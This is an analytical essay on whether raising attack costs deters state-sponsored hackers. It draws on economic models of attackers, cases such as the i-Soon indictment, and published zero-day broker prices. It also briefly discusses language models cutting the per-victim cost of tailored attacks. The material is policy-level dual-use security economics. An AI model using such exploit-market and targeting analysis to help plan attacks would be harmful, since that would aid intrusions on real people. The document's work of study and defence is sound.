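# State-Sponsored Attackers and the Limits of Deterrence by Cost

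## What deterrence by cost assumes, and who state-sponsored attackers are

Deterrence by cost means protecting a computer system by making attacks on it more expensive than they are worth to the attacker. It is a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages attacks by making success unlikely or expensive. Deterrence by punishment relies instead on the threat of retaliation. Spam filters, bank fraud checks and limits on password guesses let some attacks through but protect most people well enough, because most attackers want money and give up when an attack stops paying.

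State-sponsored attackers may not fit this pattern. They are government agencies, or contractors or groups working for them, that break into computer systems. An intelligence service that reads a foreign minister's email doesn't need to sell what it finds, so it is unclear why a higher cost would make it give up. This question matters to anyone whose defences work by raising costs, including developers trying to keep hostile states from misusing frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time.

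### How an imperfect defence deters a thief

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the older model of security cannot describe the internet as a whole. In that model, one attacker keeps trying against one defender until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley counts two billion internet users, who would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one. Most people therefore never face an attacker determined to break into their particular account, and many ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed.

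Money explains much of the rest. The profit condition is the rule that an attack is worth making only if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. In symbols:

p × g > c

Here p is the chance of success, g is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a fake bank message costs a fraudster 10 cents to send, and one recipient in a thousand loses $500 to it. Each message brings in 50 cents on average, for a profit of 40 cents. If a filter blocks nine messages in ten, the chance of success falls to one in ten thousand. Each message then brings in only 5 cents on average, for a loss of 5 cents, so the fraudster has no financial reason to continue even though the fraud still occasionally works.

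In Herley's version, the gain is an average over all attempts, including failures, and the cost covers everything from finding a suitable victim to turning access into cash. That last step is often the hard one, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. A thief with a stolen password therefore also needs a "money mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used once or twice. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives a simpler example. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

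An attacker pays a fixed cost once, before attacking the first target, and then a cost per attempt for each attack. If the fraudster first had to buy software for $4,000, he or she would need 10,000 unfiltered messages, at 40 cents' profit each, to recover the money. For more skilled intruders, the fixed cost may be an exploit (working code that uses a software flaw) or an exploit chain (several exploits used together). Exploits for zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix, can be very expensive.

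Schechter and Smith (2003) observed in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that a thief weighs the fixed cost of an exploit against the total takings from every organisation that runs the same software. A firm is therefore not safe merely because its own data are worth less than the exploit. For a thief who robs one victim after another, they calculated the exploit's value as the expected profit from a single theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes the flaw and leads to a patch. An exploit that earns $1,000 per theft, with a one-in-fifty chance of exposure each time, is worth $50,000. Doubling the chance of exposure reduces its value to $25,000, even though no single break-in has become harder.

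All of this work concerns thieves. Herley separates financial from non-financial attacks and analyses the financial ones. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves, unlike terrorists, avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money. In *Economics and Internet Security*, a survey of the field, Moore and Anderson (2011) draw the general lesson that a defender has to consider an attacker's motivation as well as capabilities. When a state sponsors an attack, the motivation depends partly on who carries it out.

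### Agencies, contractors, vendors and criminals

Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) proposed a scale of state responsibility for attacks that governments may ignore, encourage, support or conduct. The scale runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", according to TaoSecurity's blog post *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012).

Among state-sponsored attackers, agency staff are the most closely integrated into government. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, lists among its examples Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, Israel's Unit 8200 and North Korea's Bureau 121. The UK government names three units with cyber capabilities inside the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency: 26165, 74455 and 29155. The state funds their operations from its budget, and no single operation has to pay for itself.

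Contractors paid for each successful hack still face the profit condition, with the fee in place of the loot. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of staff at the Chinese company i-Soon, unsealed in March 2025, describes one such contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about 2016 to 2023 i-Soon hacked email accounts, phones, servers and websites for China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, and its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They say at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries worked with the company, which charged them the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox it successfully hacked. At $10,000 an inbox and a hypothetical success rate of one in twenty, i-Soon would lose money on average if each attempt cost more than $500.

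i-Soon's staff sometimes hacked targets on their own initiative and then offered the data to different bureaus. Freelancers work this way too. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes a hacker, Yin KeCheng, who told an associate in 2013 that he hoped selling stolen American data would pay for a car.

A commercial surveillance vendor sells spyware and exploits to governments, which then run the attacks themselves. A company can be both a vendor and a contractor. i-Soon also sold software for breaking into Outlook, Gmail and Twitter accounts, and trained police staff to hack without its help. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 the Ministry of Public Security used the Gmail tool to get into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper. A company that sells the same tool to many bureaus can spread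 the fixed cost of building it among them.

Criminals make up the last group, and their ties to the state vary most. Some states only tolerate them, while others also give them tasks. According to the UK's National Crime Agency, the Russian group Evil Corp stole over $100 million from banks and other financial institutions, and before 2019 Russian intelligence also tasked it with attacks and espionage against NATO allies. Russia does not always tolerate cybercriminals, though. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes a series of high-profile arrests there after a long period in which the authorities hardly interfered. Criminals count as state-sponsored attackers if they take orders from a state agency, but not if they steal only for personal gain.

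A state can also use what criminals have already stolen. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government disclosed in July 2026 that Russia had spied on targets around the world using passwords and other credentials from Lumma Stealer, a criminal tool that collects data from infected devices in bulk. In such a case, thieves seeking profit have already done the work of breaking in. A defence that drives those thieves out of business may therefore deprive a state of some access, even if nothing deters the state itself.

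These categories overlap, and groups split, merge and change their names. According to Chatham House, companies such as Google and Microsoft avoid claiming that a state commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. They look at the group's targets, timing and shared tools, and state how confident they are. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is thus often a matter of degree. The legal test is stricter, because under the law of armed conflict, Chatham House says, financing or equipping a hacker group is not enough alone to make a state responsible for the group's acts. Working through outsiders makes it easier for a government to deny involvement, which is one reason to accept contractors who are less skilled than its own staff.

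State-sponsored attackers pursue four main aims: espionage, sabotage, surveillance and revenue. Espionage is the theft of secrets. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that French authorities blame a unit within Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for attempts on email accounts in their defence ministry in 2017. Sabotage is the disruption of something the victim depends on. The UK government and EU states hold the same centre responsible for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter. Surveillance is the tracking of individuals. US prosecutors say i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses inside China from which people had visited a dissident newspaper's website. North Korea's thefts are the main example of attacks for revenue.

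### The argument that cost does not deter states

The case against relying on cost has four premises.

1. Safeguards mostly raise the cost per attempt.
2. Profit-seekers stop when that cost exceeds the expected gain.
3. States need no revenue from an attack.
4. States' budgets dwarf the cost of an attempt.

The conclusion is that raising costs does not deter states.

The best-known popular version of this view comes from *This World of Ours*, a humorous column that Mickens (2014) wrote for a computing magazine. He told readers that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", the Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. In his account, a good password and some care with strange emails will probably be enough against everyone else, but nothing will work against the Mossad. A table in the column recommends strong passwords against a former partner, strong passwords and common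 sense against organised criminals, and, against the Mossad, perhaps magical amulets, or faking one's own death and moving into a submarine. The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted the passage "for your amusement" in *Mickens on Security* (2015).

Mickens was complaining about researchers who study exotic attacks while ordinary people struggle with passwords, not offering a theory of how states behave. The four premises imply that a state will keep trying whatever the cost. Taken literally, Mickens's joke implies that it will also succeed, so that p is close to one whatever the defender does. The i-Soon case is evidence against that stronger claim, at least for contractors. Prosecutors allege that in 2017 i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and failed. In 2018 one of the defendants, who had by then left the company, tried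 about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration. That attack also failed, in part because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. i-Soon had only about a hundred employees, so these failures are weak evidence of what a first-rank agency could have done. They also don't show deterrence, since the first failure did not prevent the second attempt.

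Few people dispute that profit-seekers stop an attack when it no longer pays, though they may then attack elsewhere. Friedman (2011), in *Economic and Policy Frameworks for Cybersecurity Risks*, cites phishing gangs that switched from Hong Kong to Chinese web addresses once the Hong Kong authorities got better at shutting them down. The other three premises are open to challenge.

Many safeguards mostly raise the cost per attempt. Lowering the chance of success has much the same effect on a patient attacker, who needs more attempts for each success. Exposure can hurt an attacker without raising the cost per attempt. In Schechter and Smith's model, better detection halves the value of an exploit without changing the cost of using it. A state faces a version of this as loss on discovery, which is what an attacker forfeits when someone notices an operation. This may include tools, access, secrecy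 and political standing. A large budget can replace a tool, but it is less clear that money can restore secrecy.

The claim that states need no revenue holds for agencies engaged in espionage or sabotage, but not for North Korea's thefts. Nor does it hold for contractors and freelancers, who must earn more than they spend even when their customer does not. Even an agency with no interest in revenue will pay only so much. Friedman argues that an attacker's budget for stealing a company's secrets depends on what the secrets are worth, and is limited by the cost of getting them another way, such as bribing an insider. Friedman expects attackers to be willing to pay a lot to reach national security targets.

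Agencies have many targets and limited money, so they pick the operations they value most. The premise leaves out this budget constraint because it compares a state's entire resources with the price of a single attempt. A bureau that bought a hundred inboxes at i-Soon's highest price would spend $7.5 million. That may be trivial for a national intelligence service but a serious sum for a provincial police department, and according to the indictment, the bureaus that bought from i-Soon sometimes operated independently of one another.

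The budget constraint also means that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Even if all four premises are true, they only remove the profit condition. An agency that never needs to make money may still drop its less important targets when each one becomes more expensive, and keep attacking the few it cares about most. This makes a great difference to the targets it drops, though whether to call it "deterrence" is partly a matter of definition.

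Western governments act as if costs matter to states. When the EU imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence officers, criminals and companies in July 2026, its diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the measures in *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* as raising the costs of Russia's behaviour. That description states the purpose of the sanctions but isn't evidence that they work. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's employees understood their work could bring American sanctions and criminal charges, and did it anyway.

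## How economists model an attacker who need not make a profit

Models of thieves still help explain state attackers, because some of a thief's problems have nothing to do with money. Thieves and spies both lose an exploit when the software's maker patches the flaw. Other problems, such as turning a stolen password into cash, disappear when the attacker only wants to read someone's email. A state need not make a profit, but it still has to decide how to spend a limited budget, and economists have a standard way of analysing such decisions.

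### A thief who reuses one flaw

Schechter and Smith derive their rule for valuing an exploit by adding up the profit from every theft it makes possible, after subtracting the expected punishment. The expected profit from one theft is p × g − q × F, where p and g are as in the profit condition, q is the probability that a court convicts and punishes the thief, and F is the fine equivalent to that punishment.

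Let d be the chance that a theft exposes the flaw. A second theft is possible only if the first did not expose the flaw, which has probability 1 − d, and a third only if neither of the first two did. Adding up the whole series gives the value of the exploit:

(p × g − q × F) × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …] = (p × g − q × F) ÷ d

Suppose half of all attempts succeed, each success yields $2,500, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of a $25,000 fine and a 2% chance of exposing the flaw. The average profit is then $1,000 per attempt and the exploit is worth $50,000, as in the earlier example. If a defence halves the chance of success, the average profit falls to $375 and the exploit's value to $18,750. The value falls by more than half because the expected loot is halved while the expected fine stays at $250.

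An intelligence officer whose own government will not prosecute faces no fine, so F is zero. If the stolen secrets are again valued at $2,500, the exploit is worth $62,500. Schechter and Smith saw a similar problem with thieves in foreign jurisdictions, and wrote that the true challenge for lawmakers would be to ensure that F is not zero. The chance of exposure is the same for the officer as for the thief, so defenders who share information about attacks reduce the exploit's value to both. Schechter and Smith also recommend customised detection tools, because attackers can buy packaged ones and practise evading them. That advice applies at least as much to defending against a state, which can afford every product on the market.

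Some thieves attack many victims at once, before anyone can distribute a patch. In Schechter and Smith's model, each extra victim adds to both the potential loot and the risk of losing all of it, for instance because the police trace the payments. If every victim holds the same amount and adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief does best with about 50 victims. If victims share information and the added risk rises to two points each, the best number falls to about 25. This limit probably matters less to spies, because a secret, unlike stolen money, can't be recovered once a foreign government has read it.

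When targets differ, the thief must also choose the order in which to attack them, because exposure at one target may end the thefts before the next. An organisation benefits from being late in that order, and a reputation for detecting exploits and sharing what it learns helps to put it there. A state has a similar reason to use a fragile exploit first on the target it values most, so a foreign ministry may find it hard to avoid being attacked early, however good its reputation.

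Schechter and Smith discuss attackers with other motives only briefly. They expect terrorists to benefit from damage even if they take nothing, and to believe they have less to lose if caught. A business competitor may care about a single target and have little interest in spreading the cost of an exploit over many victims, so it is likely to look for mistakes in how that target has configured and combined its systems. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files is in much the same position.

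### Why a targeted attacker needs valuable, visible victims

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) classified attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but doubles the cost of a targeted attack, which requires work on each victim.

The difference in reach can be enormous. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign merely broke even, the same $2,800 would pay someone on the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of just 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. An attacker's revenue is the number of people reached, times the yield (the share who fall for the attack), times the average value of a victim. To match the spammer at equal cost, the targeted attacker therefore needs:

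(ratio of yields) × (ratio of average values) ≥ (ratio of people reached)

A higher success rate alone is unlikely to make up for a targeted attacker's smaller reach. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones. That 4.5-fold improvement does little for an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. Mass attacks also increase the supply of stolen passwords and lower their price, while the targeted attacker's labour costs as much as before.

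The remaining option is to pick victims worth far more than average. An attacker who reaches one person for every 10,000 a spammer reaches could match the spammer's return if victims were worth 1,000 times as much and the yield were ten times as high. This works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough, since by Herley's figures fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. But attackers often know little about what a particular computer is worth, and finding out takes time and effort, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reported from Herley's presentation of the paper.

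In later work, Herley calculated how hard it can be to find profitable victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attack in twenty to succeed to cover costs. The attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among others. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer than for one without.

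A state looking for secrets avoids much of this difficulty. It doesn't have to earn as much as a spammer, and its targets are often easy to identify because governments publish the names of their ministers and ambassadors. It still has to do the work on each victim, and an officer who spends a week on each target can attack only about fifty a year. Herley suggests creating phantom bank accounts to waste thieves' effort, and decoys could waste a spy's time too.

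Language models may be reducing the work needed to attack each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers would soon be able to tailor attacks to individual users automatically. They also expected models to find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, whereas human attackers would have searched for one difficult flaw in a product with millions. At the time, some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Cheaper tailoring lets thieves profit from poorer victims and lets states attack more targets on the same budget.

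### Attackers outside the market

Herley doesn't claim that the economics of theft applies to every attacker. Herley calls the older model, in which the defender must block every possible attack, "appropriate in high-assurance settings", meaning systems that need unusually strong security guarantees. The need to profit stops constraining an attacker only if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, and neither is true of theft. Herley considers any limited defensive effort unlikely to succeed against "unconstrained attackers".

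Some attackers who don't want money still face constraints. Herley notes that a non-financial attacker has often succeeded on getting in, for example by obtaining a celebrity's password, and so avoids the difficult work of turning access into cash. (Espionage has a difficult last step of its own, since someone has to translate and read what the agency has stolen.) Herley's analysis of non-financial attacks stops there. The published version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, leaves it to future research to find out which types of target are most at risk from them.

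Recent work on AI often leaves out the attacker who earns nothing but has a limited budget. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), for example, considers attackers equipped with state-of-the-art AI agents, but assumes that they want to maximise total profit from many victims and lack a nation-state's capabilities.

Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* comes closer to describing states. Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the attacker's total resources are probably the most important variable in cyberwar, with technical sophistication close behind. A minor change to a network's configuration or software can make a planned attack useless, so an attacker who wants to be able to disrupt a well-defended network on demand has to get inside early, keep watching, and adapt to each change. This is expensive, especially across many targets,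 so poorer attackers can do less of it. A country with the money and skill to automate the work has a significant advantage.

An intruder who stays inside a network also gives the defender more time. The defender only has to find the intruder before the attack, so it can use scans that would be too slow and expensive to run every day. Bellovin also suggests reinstalling all software at irregular intervals. If that removes the intruder, the attacker has to pay to break in again.

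Not every state operation needs such an investment. Bellovin mentions a break-in at a US Navy network, attributed to Iran, in which the attackers apparently used SQL injection, a technique common among ordinary criminals. A modest budget may be enough against targets like that. Bellovin concludes that good defences can work against all but the strongest attackers, and that nobody knows whether the strongest defences would stop those.

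A formal model of states needs some payoff other than money. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia use strategic advantage. They imagine two rival states that run the same software. A state that discovers a flaw can keep it for attacks or tell the software's maker, who fixes it for everyone. A state gets 1 if it alone holds the flaw and −1 if only its rival does. While the flaw remains unfixed, each state also loses δ (delta), because criminals may use the flaw against the state's citizens. If either state tells the maker, both get 0.

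Suppose the two are equally skilled and one state expects its rival to keep any flaw it finds. By keeping flaws as well, the state has a one-in-four chance of being the only holder, for a payoff of 1 − δ. It has a one-in-two chance that both end up holding the flaw, in which case their advantages cancel out and only the harm δ remains. (In the remaining quarter of cases, only the rival finds the flaw, so the state has no choice to make.) Keeping flaws is therefore the better policy if:

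¼ × (1 − δ) > ½ × δ

This is true when the harm, δ, is below one third. If it is greater, at least one of the two states will report flaws to the maker, and if they differ enough in skill, the weaker state will be the one to report. Both report only if δ reaches 1, because a state that expects its rival to report flaws gains by keeping the ones it finds.

Neither state in this model earns any revenue, yet both change their behaviour when an attack costs them more. The cost is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A state that keeps a flaw secret to use in attacks gives up the chance to protect its own people from it. Money also has an opportunity cost, since an agency can't spend the same dollar on two operations.

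### Spending a limited budget

An agency's choice of targets can be written as a budget problem. Let v be the value to the state of a successful operation, so that p × v is the operation's expected value. The agency chooses operations to

maximise the sum of p × v, subject to total cost ≤ budget.

Cost matters here only because it uses up part of the budget.

The solution is simplest when spending is divisible, so that half the money buys half the expected value. The agency then ranks operations by expected value per dollar of cost and fully funds each in turn, from the highest down to a cutoff where the money runs out. If it spends on one operation while another with a higher value per dollar still needs funds, it can do better by moving a dollar from the first to the second. If returns diminish, the same reasoning applies to the last dollar spent on each operation.

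A thief funds an attack only if each dollar spent brings back more than a dollar. A state agency's cutoff for funding an operation depends instead on its budget and on the other operations available. A richer agency therefore funds lower-ranked operations that a poorer one would reject.

Suppose an agency has $6m and is considering four operations, A to D. The values are expected values in arbitrary units.

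| Operation | Expected value | Original cost | Value per $1m | Cost after a safeguard on A | New value per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $2m | 20 | $6m | 6.7 |
| B | 15 | $2m | 7.5 | $2m | 7.5 |
| C | 8 | $2m | 4 | $2m | 4 |
| D | 6 | $2m | 3 | $2m | 3 |

At the original costs, the agency runs A, B and C, for a total value of 63, and leaves out D. Then a safeguard triples the cost of A. The agency can now either spend its whole budget on A, which is worth 40, or run B, C and D, which are worth 29 together, so it keeps A and drops B and C. A thief who expected to take in $4m from A would have given up, because the safeguard turns a $2m profit into a $2m loss.

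After the safeguard, B has a higher value per dollar than A. If the agency could buy part of A, it would spend $2m on B and the remaining $4m on two-thirds of A, for a total value of 41.7. But many operations are all or nothing. If A is one of them, an agency that funded B first could no longer afford A, and would end up with 29 instead of 40. When operations can't be divided, the agency has to compare whole packages of them, because choosing by value per dollar can produce a lower total.

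If its budget rises by $4m to $10m, the agency runs A, B and C again. The increase equals what the safeguard added to the cost of A. A government that cares enough can therefore cancel the safeguard's effect by paying the added cost, which a thief has no reason to do.

In this example the defender of A has paid for a safeguard that protects B and C. A safeguard can also harm bystanders. If the agency has $6m and the cost of B triples instead, it drops B and runs A, C and D, making D a target for the first time. Terrorists seem to make similar substitutions. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, hijackings fell sharply in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but the economist Walter Enders found that other types of attack replaced them one for one.

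A safeguard that makes every operation more expensive leaves the agency fewer alternatives. If all four operations cost $6m, the agency could run only A on a budget of $6m or $10m, and would need $18m to run A, B and C. The effect also depends on whether a safeguard raises the cost of an attempt or only makes failure more likely. If a safeguard cut the chance of success against A to a third but left the cost at $2m, A would be worth 13.3, and an agency that tried each target once would still run A, B and C.

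The agency gives up A only if A costs more than the entire budget or is worth less than what the same money would buy elsewhere. If A were worth 25 instead of 40, the agency with $6m would drop it after the safeguard and run B, C and D. Neither case is likely for a rich agency's most valued target. Cost is therefore more likely to change how many targets a state attacks than whether it attacks the one it values most.

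Other budget models give broadly similar results. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints*, a study of terrorists and governments, finds that an attacker with more money spreads it over more targets and concentrates less on the most valuable one. It also finds that the more a government can spend on defence, the less likely terrorists are to attack its most valuable target. That target may thus be hard to protect by raising costs, but a larger defence budget can still help.

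*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a shared system on which many financial AI agents depend. Raising the cost of an attack can lead profit-seekers to choose easier targets, but it does not remove the worst case, an attack by a state preparing to disrupt the financial system. A long record of mostly criminal attacks is therefore weak evidence of how likely that case is. The paper's model assumes that such a state is "nearly cost-insensitive" but does not demonstrate it.

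### Values nobody can measure and agencies that do not maximise

Nobody can put a number on the value of a foreign minister's email, probably not even the agency that reads it. Some of the model's conclusions don't need such numbers. An agency with $6m can't run three operations that cost $10m in total, whatever they are worth. But predicting which ones it will drop requires estimates of their value. In the example, the agency keeps A because 40 is more than 29, and a low enough estimate of A's value would reverse the decision.

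The reasoning can also become circular if an analyst concludes that a state values a target because it attacked that target. The claim that states attack what they value most could then never be proved wrong. Testing it requires separate evidence of value, such as prices. A Chinese police bureau that paid i-Soon $75,000 for an inbox presumably thought it was worth at least that much, but the price doesn't show how much more the bureau would have paid.

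Agencies may also pursue their own interests instead of the nation's. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. The agency can report the flaw, which would protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and use it in operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. It would get credit for its successful operations, while its superiors would probably never hear of successful foreign attacks on Americans. The model can account for this if v is the value to the agency, but then knowing a country's interests is not enough to predict its targets.

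A more basic objection is that agencies don't maximise anything. They may follow habit, or the official who argues most forcefully. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker examined this problem for two kinds of irrational consumer, those who stick to their habits and ignore prices and those who choose at random (Peck, 2004). He showed that in both cases consumers as a group still buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can't spend more than they have.

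The same reasoning works for the agency with $6m. Suppose it picks operations at random and runs each one it can still afford. When all four cost $2m, it runs three of them, so A has a 75% chance of being among them. When A costs $6m, the agency can afford it only if it picks A first, which has a 25% chance. The average number of operations it runs falls from 3 to 2.5. An agency that repeats the previous year's operations would also have to change its plans, since A, B and C would now cost $10m.

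Higher costs therefore reduce attacks even by an agency that doesn't maximise. The finding that an agency keeps attacking its most valuable target is less robust, because it depends on the agency knowing what it values and acting on it. Once A becomes more expensive, the maximising agency still attacks it every time, while the random agency attacks it much less often.

An article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly change which choices are available. A higher price does this, but the risk of a diplomatic scandal doesn't, because an agency can still afford the same operations. That risk can deter only officials who think ahead and care about the consequences.

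An agency's budget may not be fixed, and money may not be its scarcest resource. Anderson describes a part-time attacker working for a militant group, who wants a list of informers and has no interest in profit. This attacker has 1,000 hours a year to test a product with a million flaws, and finds one flaw a year. Even if the defender has found 100,000 flaws, the chance that they include the attacker's flaw is only 10%. If just one flaw in a hundred affects security, the attacker needs about a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender has to make. One remedy Anderson proposes is to make the critical part of a system small enough for the defender to find all its flaws.

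In this example, the state is limited by how much time its skilled staff have. A government can give an agency more money fairly quickly, but training people to break into difficult targets takes longer. A safeguard that uses up their time may therefore constrain a state for longer than one that only costs it money, unless the state can buy the skilled work from someone else.

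## Zero-days: large fixed costs spread over many targets

A state that lacks skilled staff can buy the results of other people's work, and exploits are often what it buys. The more targets an agency uses an exploit on, the less it pays for each. If K is the fixed cost of the exploit, n the number of targets and c the cost per attempt, the average cost per target is:

K ÷ n + c

Suppose an exploit chain for a phone costs $7 million and each attempt takes another $2,000 of staff time. An agency that uses the chain on ten people pays $702,000 per target. With a thousand targets, the average falls to $9,000, slightly less than the lowest price i-Soon charged for an inbox. A high fixed cost therefore mainly keeps out attackers with few targets. An agency can't spread the cost indefinitely, though, because each use risks exposing the flaw.

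### How a state obtains a zero-day

Large agencies both develop exploits and buy them. CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 showed that the agency had 14 exploits for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and had bought four of them, according to Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich (*The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Council on Foreign Relations). The other ten presumably came from the CIA's own staff or from partner agencies.

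Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them. An exclusive exploit costs more because the broker promises not to sell it to anyone else. The buyer of a non-exclusive exploit saves money but can't control how carelessly the other owners use it. Smeets compares this to overfishing, because each owner has a reason to use the exploit quickly, before someone else's mistake makes it worthless. Even the buyer of an exclusive exploit faces some of this risk, because the broker or the original developer might still sell it to others.

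Some contractors develop exploits for a few allied governments. Commercial surveillance vendors supply spyware along with the exploits, so their customers need fewer skilled staff, and even a small country's police force may be able to use an exploit it could never have afforded to develop. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) conclude that vendors have given more customers access to zero-days than ever before. They also think Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits, which spreads the cost in a similar way.

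China also obtains flaws by law. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies including the Ministry of State Security. The companies bear the cost of finding the flaws. The state still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and it may have little time to use it because the product's maker already knows about the flaw.

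Theft is another possible source of zero-days. In a 2025 campaign using BRICKSTORM malware, Chinese espionage operators stole intellectual property from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues say this may have included source code, which could help the operators find new flaws in the companies' products.

Many operations don't need a zero-day. According to Smeets, even experienced intelligence agencies mainly use exploits for known flaws, which work against anyone who has not installed the patch. The price of zero-days therefore matters most for well-defended targets.

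### Confirmed sales and advertised offers

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) is a rare first-hand account of selling an exploit to a government. Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005 and then spent months in a dispute with the agency over whether it was classified. A friend with government contacts offered the exploit to several agencies in return for a tenth of the proceeds. One offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. It agreed so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low.

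Miller handed over the exploit and waited for more than two weeks while the buyer tested it. Miller grew nervous and posted a hash of it, a kind of digital fingerprint, on a public mailing list to have proof of who had found the flaw first. The two sides then settled on $50,000 without the condition, and the cheque arrived in September 2006. Miller didn't name the agency, and thought the price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

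A second attempt failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance of Miller's found a flaw in PowerPoint, and a security company eventually agreed to pay $12,000 for it. Microsoft patched the flaw 24 days after its discovery, before the sale was complete. Miller blamed the market's secrecy. Sellers didn't know whom to approach or what to charge, and couldn't prove that an exploit worked without risking its theft. Published estimates suggested that a flaw in Internet Explorer could be worth anything from $5,000 to $250,000.

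Brokers later began to advertise what they would pay. Zerodium, whose customers included government agencies, published a price list in November 2015. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation, reports that Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in Adobe Reader, $100,000 for an exploit chain that could take over an Android phone remotely, and $500,000 for one that could do the same to an iPhone. Zerodium raised its iPhone offer several times, and Dark Reading's *Zerodium Ups Ante for Zero-Day Exploits, Especially in iOS* reported the most recent increase.

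Crowdfense, a rival founded in 2017, announced a $30 million programme in 2024. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* lists offers of up to $5 million for Android exploit chains and up to $9 million for a chain that arrives by text message and works without any action by the victim. The highest public offer, $20 million, came in a post from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the post.

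| Date | Broker | Highest standing offer for iPhone exploits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5m | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2m | Dark Reading |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3m | SecurityWeek |
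| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20m | Paganini |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7m (not limited to text messages) | SecurityWeek |

None of these figures is a confirmed sale. Crowdfense said in 2018 that it had paid out more than $5 million in the first five months of an earlier programme, but that is the company's own claim. Operation Zero's post gave a price range covering everything from single components to complete chains, but some reports misread it. SecurityWeek described it as an increase from $200,000 to $20 million.

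### The executive who sold to Operation Zero

A criminal case in Washington has since provided firm evidence of what Operation Zero pays. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining a company that became Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits only to the United States and its close allies. According to court records described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams contacted Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a first contract worth about $240,000.

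The contracts dealt with some of the problems Miller had faced. Operation Zero made a first payment once it had confirmed that an exploit worked and promised more if the exploit kept working, so buyer and seller shared the risk that a patch would make it worthless. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

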